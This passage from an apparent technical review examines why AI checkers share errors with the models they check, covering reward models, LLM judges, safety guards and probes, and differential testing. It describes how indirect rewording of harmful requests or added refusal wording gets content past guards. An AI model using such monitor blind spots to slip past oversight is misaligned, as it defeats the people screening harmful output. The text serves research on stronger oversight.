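The cleanest experiment on base models concerns reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers use the scores to pick answers or to train the language model, so a reward model is a learned specification of a good answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, again changing only the seed. They did this at three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and for three tasks: chatbot answers, summaries, and the factual accuracy of summaries.

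On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size had nearly the same accuracy. They differed more when one of them chose the best of several answers and the others scored its choice. The choosing model rated its choice highly, partly because its own errors made some answers look good. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated the choice higher than those from other runs did, so they shared more of the choosing model's errors. This gap didn't disappear at larger sizes.

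Combining five reward models helped more when each came from a separate pretraining run. In one summarisation test, answers picked by a single reward model beat the original language model's answers 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% with five reward models from one pretraining run and 90% with five from separate runs.

This difference reflects more than the seed, because pretraining stopped before one full pass through the text collection, so each run also saw a different sample. The samples came from the same source, however, and a developer who pretrains on text from elsewhere might see a larger difference.

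Even separately pretrained reward models shared serious errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against them, about half of the chatbot's answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, except those from models trained for factual accuracy, which became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave these changes high scores, so averaging their scores didn't help. The researchers suggest that training pushes the language model towards answers far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

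A comparison of two evaluators gives some evidence that shared fine-tuning data makes models err together. One was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the original reward model, and the other was PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on them. PaLM 2 detected more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The larger reward model apparently missed some of this damage, perhaps because of the shared preferences, but PaLM 2 also differed from it in other ways.

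### Labels and text from another model

A second network can also pick up errors from the labels it learns from. Goel and colleagues studied this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Each pair had a weak model of one to three billion parameters and a strong one of seven to nine billion. They fine-tuned the weak model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the strong model on correct labels.

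Every task had two possible answers, so whenever both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer. The weak model got some test questions wrong that the strong model got right when trained on correct labels. When trained on the weak model's labels instead, the strong model repeated 28% of these errors. Some of them would have occurred anyway, because fine-tuning on a different random subset alone changed about 11% of predictions. On the examples the weak model had labelled for training, the strong model repeated about 44% of such errors.

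The labels also passed on knowledge, and the strong model became more accurate than the weak one. It gained most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes.

A model can pass its traits to another model through text that has nothing to do with those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and students sometimes developed the same obsession. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a small open model from the Qwen family. Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

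A developer who fine-tunes a checker on text from the checked model may therefore need to do more than remove visibly bad examples if both models have the same base. The result is weaker evidence about shared errors than the labelling experiment, because a preference for cats isn't a wrong answer. The follow-up also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, full fine-tuning may carry less of this risk.

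### Language models from different companies

Many developers use a language model from another company as the checker, hoping it will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

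When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than random choices would.

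The researchers fitted a regression to all the pairs to find out what made some more alike than others. The table gives the predicted rate for two models of average accuracy that have nothing in common, and how that rate changes when they share something.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different company and architecture | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
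| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not known |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The effect of a shared architecture partly reflects shared base models, because many models on Hugging Face are adapted from a few well-known ones. The regression also overstates its precision because it treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, though they come from only 349 models. But the main result doesn't depend on such details. Even two models with different makers and architectures choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by chance.

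A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model either. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A developer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection, and could have discovered this only by comparing their answers.

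In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' differences from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65, and whether models came from the same company had no clear effect. The researchers subtracted the same human score from every model's rating, which inevitably produces part of that correlation because any quirk of the human rater looks like an error that all the models share.

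They also simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure measures how similar the models' decisions were, whether right or wrong.

Kohli found even less benefit from mixing companies. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the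 result, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

That panel had only two same-company pairs, so it can't measure the effect of a common company precisely. The 210 pairs in *SynthAVE* showed a larger difference, with an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The *SynthAVE* panel varied prompts as well as models, which may have made judges from the same family look especially alike.

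Architecture may matter more for language models than it did for image classifiers. Nearly all language models are transformers, which relate each word directly to the words before it. Mamba is an alternative that carries a running summary of the text forward. Goel and colleagues compared two models from one developer's Falcon3 family, a Mamba model and a transformer, with transformers of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral. The table gives the similarities in CAPA.

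| CAPA with another company's model | Falcon3 transformer | Falcon3 Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Mistral, base | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.173 | 0.067 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.158 | 0.058 |

They conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, since the two base Falcon models resembled each other (0.062) more than either resembled the outside models. Yet in all four rows, the Mamba model is less than half as similar to the outside model as the transformer is. The test included only one Mamba family, so the difference could be specific to that family, but it is a reason to test Mamba checkers further.

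### Judges that favour similar models

Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstates the accuracy of models less accurate than it, especially those from the same company, and understates the accuracy of more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the models it graded. Accurate models deserve higher scores and may also be more similar to a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, which left correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama had scored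 51%.

Excluding a judge's own answers from the comparison is therefore not enough to make it fair. The researchers point out that their correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. To prove that, they would have to make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's capability.

### Do more capable models make more similar mistakes?

In the regression on HELM answers, accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company. If two models from different companies are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts they will choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time, instead of 60%. After controlling for accuracy, a model's generation made almost no difference on Hugging Face.

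Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group, so that versions of one model wouldn't inflate the result. Similarity rose with accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, and in all 14 subjects of one collection. Models from different developers may still share an origin, since both developers may have trained on text from the same third model.

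The models in these two studies date from early 2025 or earlier. More recent evidence agrees with the studies but is limited. The effective votes that Hossain and colleagues published in 2026 imply an average error correlation of about 0.56 among three frontier models and 0.20 among five small open ones. This difference is only suggestive, because correlation also depends on how difficult the test is for each panel.

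A more capable checker makes fewer mistakes, but if the trend is real, a larger share of them may coincide with the checked model's. Higher accuracy can easily outweigh the extra correlation, so the trend alone doesn't show that oversight gets worse, only that coverage may improve less than you would expect from the checker's accuracy.

### Other explanations for the trend

Some of the trend could come from how researchers measure similarity. Suppose weak models choose at random among three wrong options, while strong models can rule out one of the three. Two strong models guessing between the remaining two will then agree half the time instead of a third, even though neither has learned a mistake from the other or from common data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may prefer wrong options that are closer to the truth. But Goel and colleagues also saw the trend in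 error consistency, which ignores the option chosen, and in a version of CAPA that ignores the models' confidence, so neither tempting options nor growing confidence can explain all of it.

A more serious possibility is that strong models fail together because only hard questions are left for them to fail on. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, two models from the same population have an error correlation of

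φ = Var(θ) / (μ(1 − μ)),

where θ is the difficulty function and μ its average. Suppose weak models fail 40% of the time on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. Then φ is 0.04. If strong models fail 80% of the time on the hardest 5% of questions and 0.5% of the time on the rest, φ is 0.70. Their errors look far more alike although, on any given question, the models still fail independently.

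Goel and colleagues tested this by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in every group and only slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is some evidence against the explanation, but they averaged over models of all abilities, so the test doesn't show whether the trend remains among equally hard questions. They also measured difficulty from the models' own answers, and Jo and colleagues have shown that this approach can hide shared mistakes or explain them away.

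Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which avoids that problem. If the nine models' errors had been independent at each level of difficulty, their majority would have been right on about 94% of items instead of 72%. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of that shortfall, or 13.5% with finer difficulty groups. This suggests that the models' shared errors are mostly not due to items that people find ambiguous. Some items may still be hard for language models in general. The result also doesn't test the capability trend, because all nine models had similar accuracy.

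Wrong answer keys could also produce the trend. Suppose 2% of the keys are wrong, and when any two models both really get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option 40% of the time.

| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Each really wrong | 50% | 8% |
| Both really wrong | 35% | 5% |
| Same wrong option, real | 40% | 40% |
| Same wrong option, according to the key | about 40% | about 55% |

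The strong models make few real errors, so questions with wrong answer keys make up a much larger share of their apparent errors than of weaker models'. The strong models usually agree on the true answer to these questions, which makes their errors look more alike. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues rechecked the keys, so this could explain some of the trend they found.

Wrong answer keys probably don't account for shared errors in general. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models missed. If wrong keys were the cause, most models should have chosen the same "wrong" option on each question. Instead, the share choosing the most popular option varied fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choice would give, to 100%. Many of the 160 were apparently just hard. Kohli also examined the 179 items on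 which at least 80% of people agreed, where a wrong label is unlikely, and the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Shared training data remains a plausible cause. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow requests, and Goel and colleagues suggest that developers use similar data for this fine-tuning. Kohli's nine models also shared a bias toward answering "contradiction". This bias accounted for just over half of the mistakes on items that all nine got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. The models may have picked up this use of the word from older benchmark data. Checking these explanations requires knowing what the models were trained on, but the studies had only the models' answers.

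### How strong is the evidence for each cause?

The ranking below orders effects by how well established they are, not by their size. An experiment that changes one ingredient counts for more than a comparison of released models, no matter how many models the comparison includes.

| Ingredient | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Very strong that a new seed alone leaves most errors shared | Small image classifiers |
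| Base model | Strong: reward models from one pretraining run share more errors | Separate runs also saw different samples of text |
| Labels from another model | Strong: the student repeats some of the labeller's errors | Small models and two-answer tasks |
| Training data | Moderate: errors differ most between models trained on different data | The objective often changed too |
| Capability | Moderate: the trend appears in several datasets | Wrong keys and question difficulty may explain part of it |
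| Company | Moderate for a small effect | Its size varies widely between studies |
| Architecture | Moderate for a small effect in vision, weak for language models | One Mamba family |
| Training objective | Weak | Two models in the main comparison |

The base model and the source of labels are also among the easiest ingredients for a developer to change. A checker fine-tuned from the same base as the model it checks, on labels that model produced, would combine two of the best-supported causes of shared errors.

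## When do a safety classifier and the model it screens rely on the same shortcuts?

Two networks trained only on correct labels can still share errors if both rely on the same shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions instead of the shapes, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

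Tests on pictures with the original layout could not have revealed this, because rules based on position and shape give the same answers on those pictures. Real datasets contain such cues too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had largely learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, recognising the hospital worked fairly well until the network received scans from new ones.

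### Two cues and two networks

Suppose a network has to flag harmful requests, and each request carries two cues. The first is whether it contains an alarming word, which is easy to detect, so it has a value of +3 if the word is present and −3 if it is absent. The second is whether the writer wants help with something harmful, which is harder to work out from the text, so it is only +1 or −1. In the training data the cues always agree. The network computes

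score = a × word + b × intent

and flags the request if the score is positive.

Let y be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. With the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y × score)), each step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to y times its cue. That product is 3 for the word and 1 for the intent on every training example, so a grows three times as fast as b. Once the scores are right by a wide margin, almost no error remains and both weights nearly stop growing.

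The table follows two networks that start from different random weights.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (a, b) | 0.2, −0.1 | −0.3, 0.4 |
| After training adds 1.5 to a and 0.5 to b | 1.7, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.9 |
| Score: harmful, with the word | +5.5 | +4.5 |
| Score: harmful, without the word | −4.7 | −2.7 |
| Score: harmless, with the word | +4.7 | +2.7 |

Both networks fail exactly when the cues disagree. If the cues disagree on 1% of the requests that arrive in use, each network fails on that same 1%. One network used to check the other would catch none of the other's failures, so its coverage would be zero. Neither network would fail on a test set from the same source as the training data, however large, because the cues always agree there.

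Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found the same behaviour in full-size image classifiers. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce networks that rely on the simplest cue available. The researchers made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Networks with four architectures all reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs between classes did not change their outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The photographs were usable, since one of the architectures told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

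Simplicity bias can even make a network less accurate. In another dataset that Shah and colleagues built, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and several more complex cues were always right. Fully connected networks of six sizes still relied on the simple cue and got about 5% of the test examples wrong. Ensembles of separately trained networks also ignored the complex cues in their datasets.

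These datasets were designed so that one cue was much simpler than the rest. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier researchers used such semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Architecture can also rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have used position to tell stars from moons. Still, inputs designed to cause errors in one model often cause errors in others trained on similar data. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the same cues being simple for different networks.

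### Harmless text that classifiers flag

Safety classifiers, often called guards, label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. They found that the services often relied on words for identity groups, such as "black". One dataset had 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful. Google's service classified 385 of them as toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

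The services also missed a lot of hate speech that contained no slurs. On the same dataset, which is partly machine-written, the Perspective service flagged 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75% of hateful ones. These services may have changed since 2024.

There is less evidence about language. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which markers of African-American English correlated with hate-speech labels, and studies in which moderation was less accurate outside English. The lower accuracy may arise because classifiers were trained on too few examples in those languages, rather than because they treat the language as a cue.

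Alarming words are a better-documented shortcut. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that guards often relied on particular keywords and became much less accurate when the keywords changed. Several current guards, however, have fairly low false-alarm rates. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on language models. The Granite guard's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, which was only four prompts, and two other guards had no false alarms. A new guard described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with harmful-sounding words, such as a question about killing a computer process.

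Some developers instead use probes, which are small classifiers that read the screened model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. *The Illusion of Intent* tested whether probes detect intent or just vocabulary. It measured AUROC, the probability that a harmful prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the telltale words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes usually gave harmless prompts the higher score.

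### Harmful text that classifiers pass

Refusal wording can also cause the opposite error, leading a guard to classify harmful content as safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set. Of its 21,286 responses to harmful prompts, 10,651 were refusals, all labeled "unharmful". A guard trained on this data can therefore score well by treating any refusal as safe, although a response can contain both a refusal and harmful content.

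The researchers added refusal wording to 282 otherwise unchanged harmful responses. At least one of three such additions changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the responses, compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their rates for neutral sentences. This pattern is consistent with the training data having created the shortcut, although the guards also differ in other ways.

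General language models used as safety judges show a similar effect. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven judges which of two answers was safer. The answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine judges, from four companies, favoured the apologetic version by a net margin of 39 to 97 percentage points. Of the other two, one was nearly neutral and one preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

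In a more realistic comparison between two models' answers, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by at most 15 points, and lengthening them shifted it by less than 2.5. The judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. But a panel drawn from those nine judges would mostly repeat the same mistake, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that even their best panels remained sensitive to such cues.

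### Measuring a guard together with the model it screens

These studies test classifiers alone, so they don't show whether the screened model fails on the same inputs. Hardly anyone has measured that directly. The dangerous case is a harmful request that the classifier passes and the model answers. If the model refuses the request, whether the classifier catches it makes little difference.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this case for seven monitors: four text guards, two probes, and Latent Guard, which also reads the model's activations. Karne had a language model rewrite 647 harmful requests to ask for the same thing indirectly, directly and bluntly. Two people checked a sample of 100 and judged the meaning to be the same in 97% and 100% of cases. In eight attempts at each request, the screened model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 340 of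 the indirect versions at least once, compared with 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives the results for indirect requests. Coverage is the share flagged among the 340 requests that the model answered. Karne doesn't report the correlation between the two failures (phi), but it can be calculated from the published rates.

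| Monitor | Coverage | Flagged among refused requests | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 26% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3Guard | 26% | 55% | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | 47% | 63% | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 55% | 63% | 0.08 |
| Linear probe | 21% | 67% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | 22% | 71% | 0.49 |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 66% | 0.42 |

Every monitor caught a smaller share of the requests that the model answered than of those it refused. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the overall difference is small enough to be due to chance, but among direct requests, the monitor flagged 78% of those the model refused and only 39% of those the model answered.

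Wording accounts for much of the overlap between the guard's errors and the model's. For Qwen3Guard, the correlation between the two (phi) is between 0.2 and 0.3 within each level of wording, but about 0.5 when the three levels are pooled. Changing the wording of the same requests from blunt to indirect raises the model's failure rate from 2% to 53% and the guard's miss rate from about 1% to 60%.

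Karne had the answers graded against the original requests to check whether the indirect versions were milder, which would have made the model right to answer them. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered when softened, 297 (86%) got at least one answer that two automatic graders both rated harmful. Human raters judged nearly all the answers they saw harmful. Differences between topics don't explain the gap either, since the guards together caught more refused requests than answered ones in all eight categories of harm.

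Karne also compared the two models' activations. In each model, the average difference between activations for known harmful and harmless prompts gives a direction, and a request's position along it serves as a harm reading. For the 344 requests, the reading fell between the blunt version and the version the screened model answered, by 3.8 standard deviations in that model and 2.1 in Qwen3Guard. The scales differ, so the two falls aren't directly comparable, but both readings changed with the wording.

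Karne then changed Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text. Adding the average shift from indirect to blunt wording raised the share of answered requests that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%, whereas a random shift of the same size left it at 26%. A shift calculated from harmless requests alone raised it to 96%. These results are good evidence that the guard responds strongly to bluntness itself, although Karne tested only one guard this way.

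### Where a shared cue could come from

The guard and the model it screens may both have learned the cue from ordinary web text, where people often describe harmful acts in blunt words. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors, which makes this plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the web text used to train either model.

A classifier and the model it screens may also rely on the same shortcuts because they share a base model. Karne repeated the test of the four text guards with Qwen3-32B, which is from the same family as Qwen3Guard, as the screened model. With indirect wording, Qwen3Guard was 1.4 times as likely to flag a request that the model refused as one it answered, compared with 2.1 times when Gemma was the screened model. The ratios for the other guards also fell, so the shared family produced no visible extra overlap. However, this is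 only one pair, and Qwen3-32B answered more of the requests than Gemma did.

Sharing the model's activations seems to matter more. The three monitors that read them have the highest correlations in the table. WildGuard was trained on the same dataset as the probes, but it is a separate network that reads the text, and its phi is 0.16, compared with nearly 0.5 for the probes. WildGuard also had far more training examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result agrees with the earlier experiment, in which CLIP repeated more of ResNet18's errors when it worked from ResNet18's embedding.

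A guard can also pick up a cue from text written by other models. Feng and colleagues explain that developers often get the safe responses in a guard's training data from models trained to refuse, and the harmful ones from models without that training. Responses with refusal wording are then almost always labeled "safe". A screened model might begin with a refusal and then help anyway, and the refusal wording would lead the guard to pass the harmful response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists such responses among the recurring errors of a guard under development. Neither study measured how often a deployed model and its guard fail together this way.

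The last possibility is that developers train the model to refuse and the guard to classify on the same data. No experiment here varied this, so the case for it rests on analogy. Refusal training does produce shortcuts of the same kind as classifier training:

- *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained with one defence, StruQ, refused about 70% of harmless texts containing words such as "ignore" or "override". The test had only 61 texts.
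- *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that training against prompt attacks made models more likely to disregard content late in a prompt, even when all of it was harmless.
- *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes reasoning models that picked up formatting and sensitive words early in safety training, which left little error from which to learn about harmful intent. The same thing happens to the second weight in the toy example.
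- *Safety Mirage* (2025) examined models that take a picture and a question, and found that safety training tied refusals to particular words in the question.

Karne's training experiments show how easily a guard can learn such a cue. Fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, with only ordinary prompts as harmless examples, raised its coverage of held-out indirect requests from 24% to 98%. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased indirectly, because it had only seen that style labelled unsafe. In another run, Karne trained it on the original harmful requests and on harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Most of these harmless prompts were indirect, and coverage fell to 4%. A developer who trained both the guard and the model on such one-sided data should expect both to learn the cue, though nobody has yet measured how much their failures would overlap.

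### How to find a shared shortcut

A developer can start by checking whether simple features predict the labels. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) found that words and length were enough to separate honest from malicious behaviour in a public sample of records from LinuxArena, a test of AI agents. That shows only that a shortcut is available. To find out whether a classifier uses it, the developer has to change the cue and see whether the verdict changes. *UNMASK* (2026) automates much of this for text classifiers. One language model proposes surface patterns and writes each as a true-or-false test that a program can run. A second model then edits texts to check whether the pattern affects the classifier's prediction.

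To find a shortcut shared by a guard and the model it screens, a developer has to make the same edit to the inputs of both and count how often both fail afterwards. Most studies of shortcuts edit the inputs of only one of them. The edit must preserve the input's meaning, and it needs a comparison. Hartmann and colleagues wrote 34 pairs of neutral identity terms and swapped one for the other, keeping the rest of the sentence unchanged. Feng and colleagues inserted neutral sentences as well as refusals, which showed that added text alone rarely changed WildGuard's verdict.

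Another approach is a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the label. XSTest does this for alarming words, but its harmless prompts can reveal only false alarms. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding matching harmful ones, halved the guard's false alarms but reduced the share of harmful responses it caught by 17 percentage points. A test with only harmless examples would have recorded this as an improvement. The test set therefore also needs harmful examples with the same vocabulary and style as the harmless ones, like the prompt pairs in *The Illusion of Intent* that share their words but differ in intent.

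Comparing internal features can suggest cues that nobody thought to test, but it requires access to both models' activations. A similar pattern in both models doesn't prove that either model's output depends on it, so Karne's intervention on the guard is more convincing than the readings alone.

A classifier and the model it screens may both fail on an input because it is hard, so joint failures alone don't show that they rely on the same cue. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language-model judges that decide whether an AI agent's action is safe to run. Two judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse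 Are Layered Safeguards?*, also found that difficulty explained much of the correlation between safeguards. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by editing only the suspected cue, because they are then comparing each request with another version of itself.

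## What can models used as oracles for one another detect, and what do they miss?

A tester needs an oracle, something that supplies the correct output for each test input. Computers can generate millions of inputs, but working out the right outputs often takes a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck in automating testing.

Differential testing avoids the bottleneck by running several programs for the same task on the same input. If each input has only one correct output and two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. People then examine only the disagreements, as in the back-to-back testing that Popov and Littlewood modelled.

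### Testing compilers against each other

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using differential testing on C compilers, which translate C programs into machine code. The testers generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed. Random strings of characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so the testers built generators at seven levels of quality, the highest of which produced programs that resembled real ones. They found that one compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1 and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

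Some differences were false alarms. The C standard leaves the results of some operations undefined, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, so the same program may produce different outputs under two correct compilers. The testers reran each disputed program with checks for such operations and discarded it if a check failed. Similarly, two networks may give an ambiguous image different labels that are both reasonable.

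If every compiler produced the same output, the system discarded the test. Any error that all the compilers shared went with it.

### DeepXplore

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, brought differential testing to neural networks. Instead of waiting for networks to disagree, their program altered inputs until they did. It started from an unlabelled input x that all the networks put in the same class c, picked one network j at random, and changed x to increase

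Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first two terms keep that probability high for the other networks while lowering it for network j. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron that no earlier test had activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. The program calculated how each pixel affected the total and adjusted the image in small steps. To keep images realistic, it could only brighten or darken the whole image, or cover parts of it as an obstruction or dirt on the lens would.

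The last term raises neuron coverage (unrelated to a checker's coverage), which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a network, since ten random inputs ran all of the networks' code but activated at most 34% of their neurons.

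The tests covered 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: recognising digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. They found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 starting inputs, at about one a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the same image was slightly darker.

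These counts show how easily a search can provoke disagreement, but they don't measure the error rate on ordinary inputs. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that the method can't find a mistake that every network makes. They thought this was unlikely to matter because developers mostly build and train networks independently. But their own networks were hardly independent. The three photograph classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, and the three driving networks were variants of one design trained on the same dataset. Mania and colleagues' figures imply that ImageNet classifiers share most of their errors.

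Disagreements were also harder to find between similar networks. The search took an average of 257 steps when two digit classifiers' training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found no disagreements in 1,000 steps. The method therefore works worst on the pairs we would expect to share the most errors.

### Doubts about neuron coverage

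The evidence for neuron coverage is weaker than the evidence for comparing networks. In one of Pei and colleagues' digit experiments, including neuron coverage made the altered images more varied but lowered the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. They considered the added variety worth the loss, since many disagreements may have the same cause.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated 2,095 test suites and checked whether those with higher neuron coverage caused more errors. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the test images less natural. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) had already suggested that the errors credited to high coverage came mostly from the search for errors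 itself. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites an experiment in which retraining on coverage-driven tests raised coverage without a matching gain in the networks' quality.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures, but these have problems too. One of the best known, NLC, depends on how widely neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's designers suggested ignoring tests that lower the score, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

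Even a perfect coverage measure would not solve the oracle problem. A set of tests can activate every neuron in two networks without revealing an error that both make.

### Differential testing in 2025 and 2026

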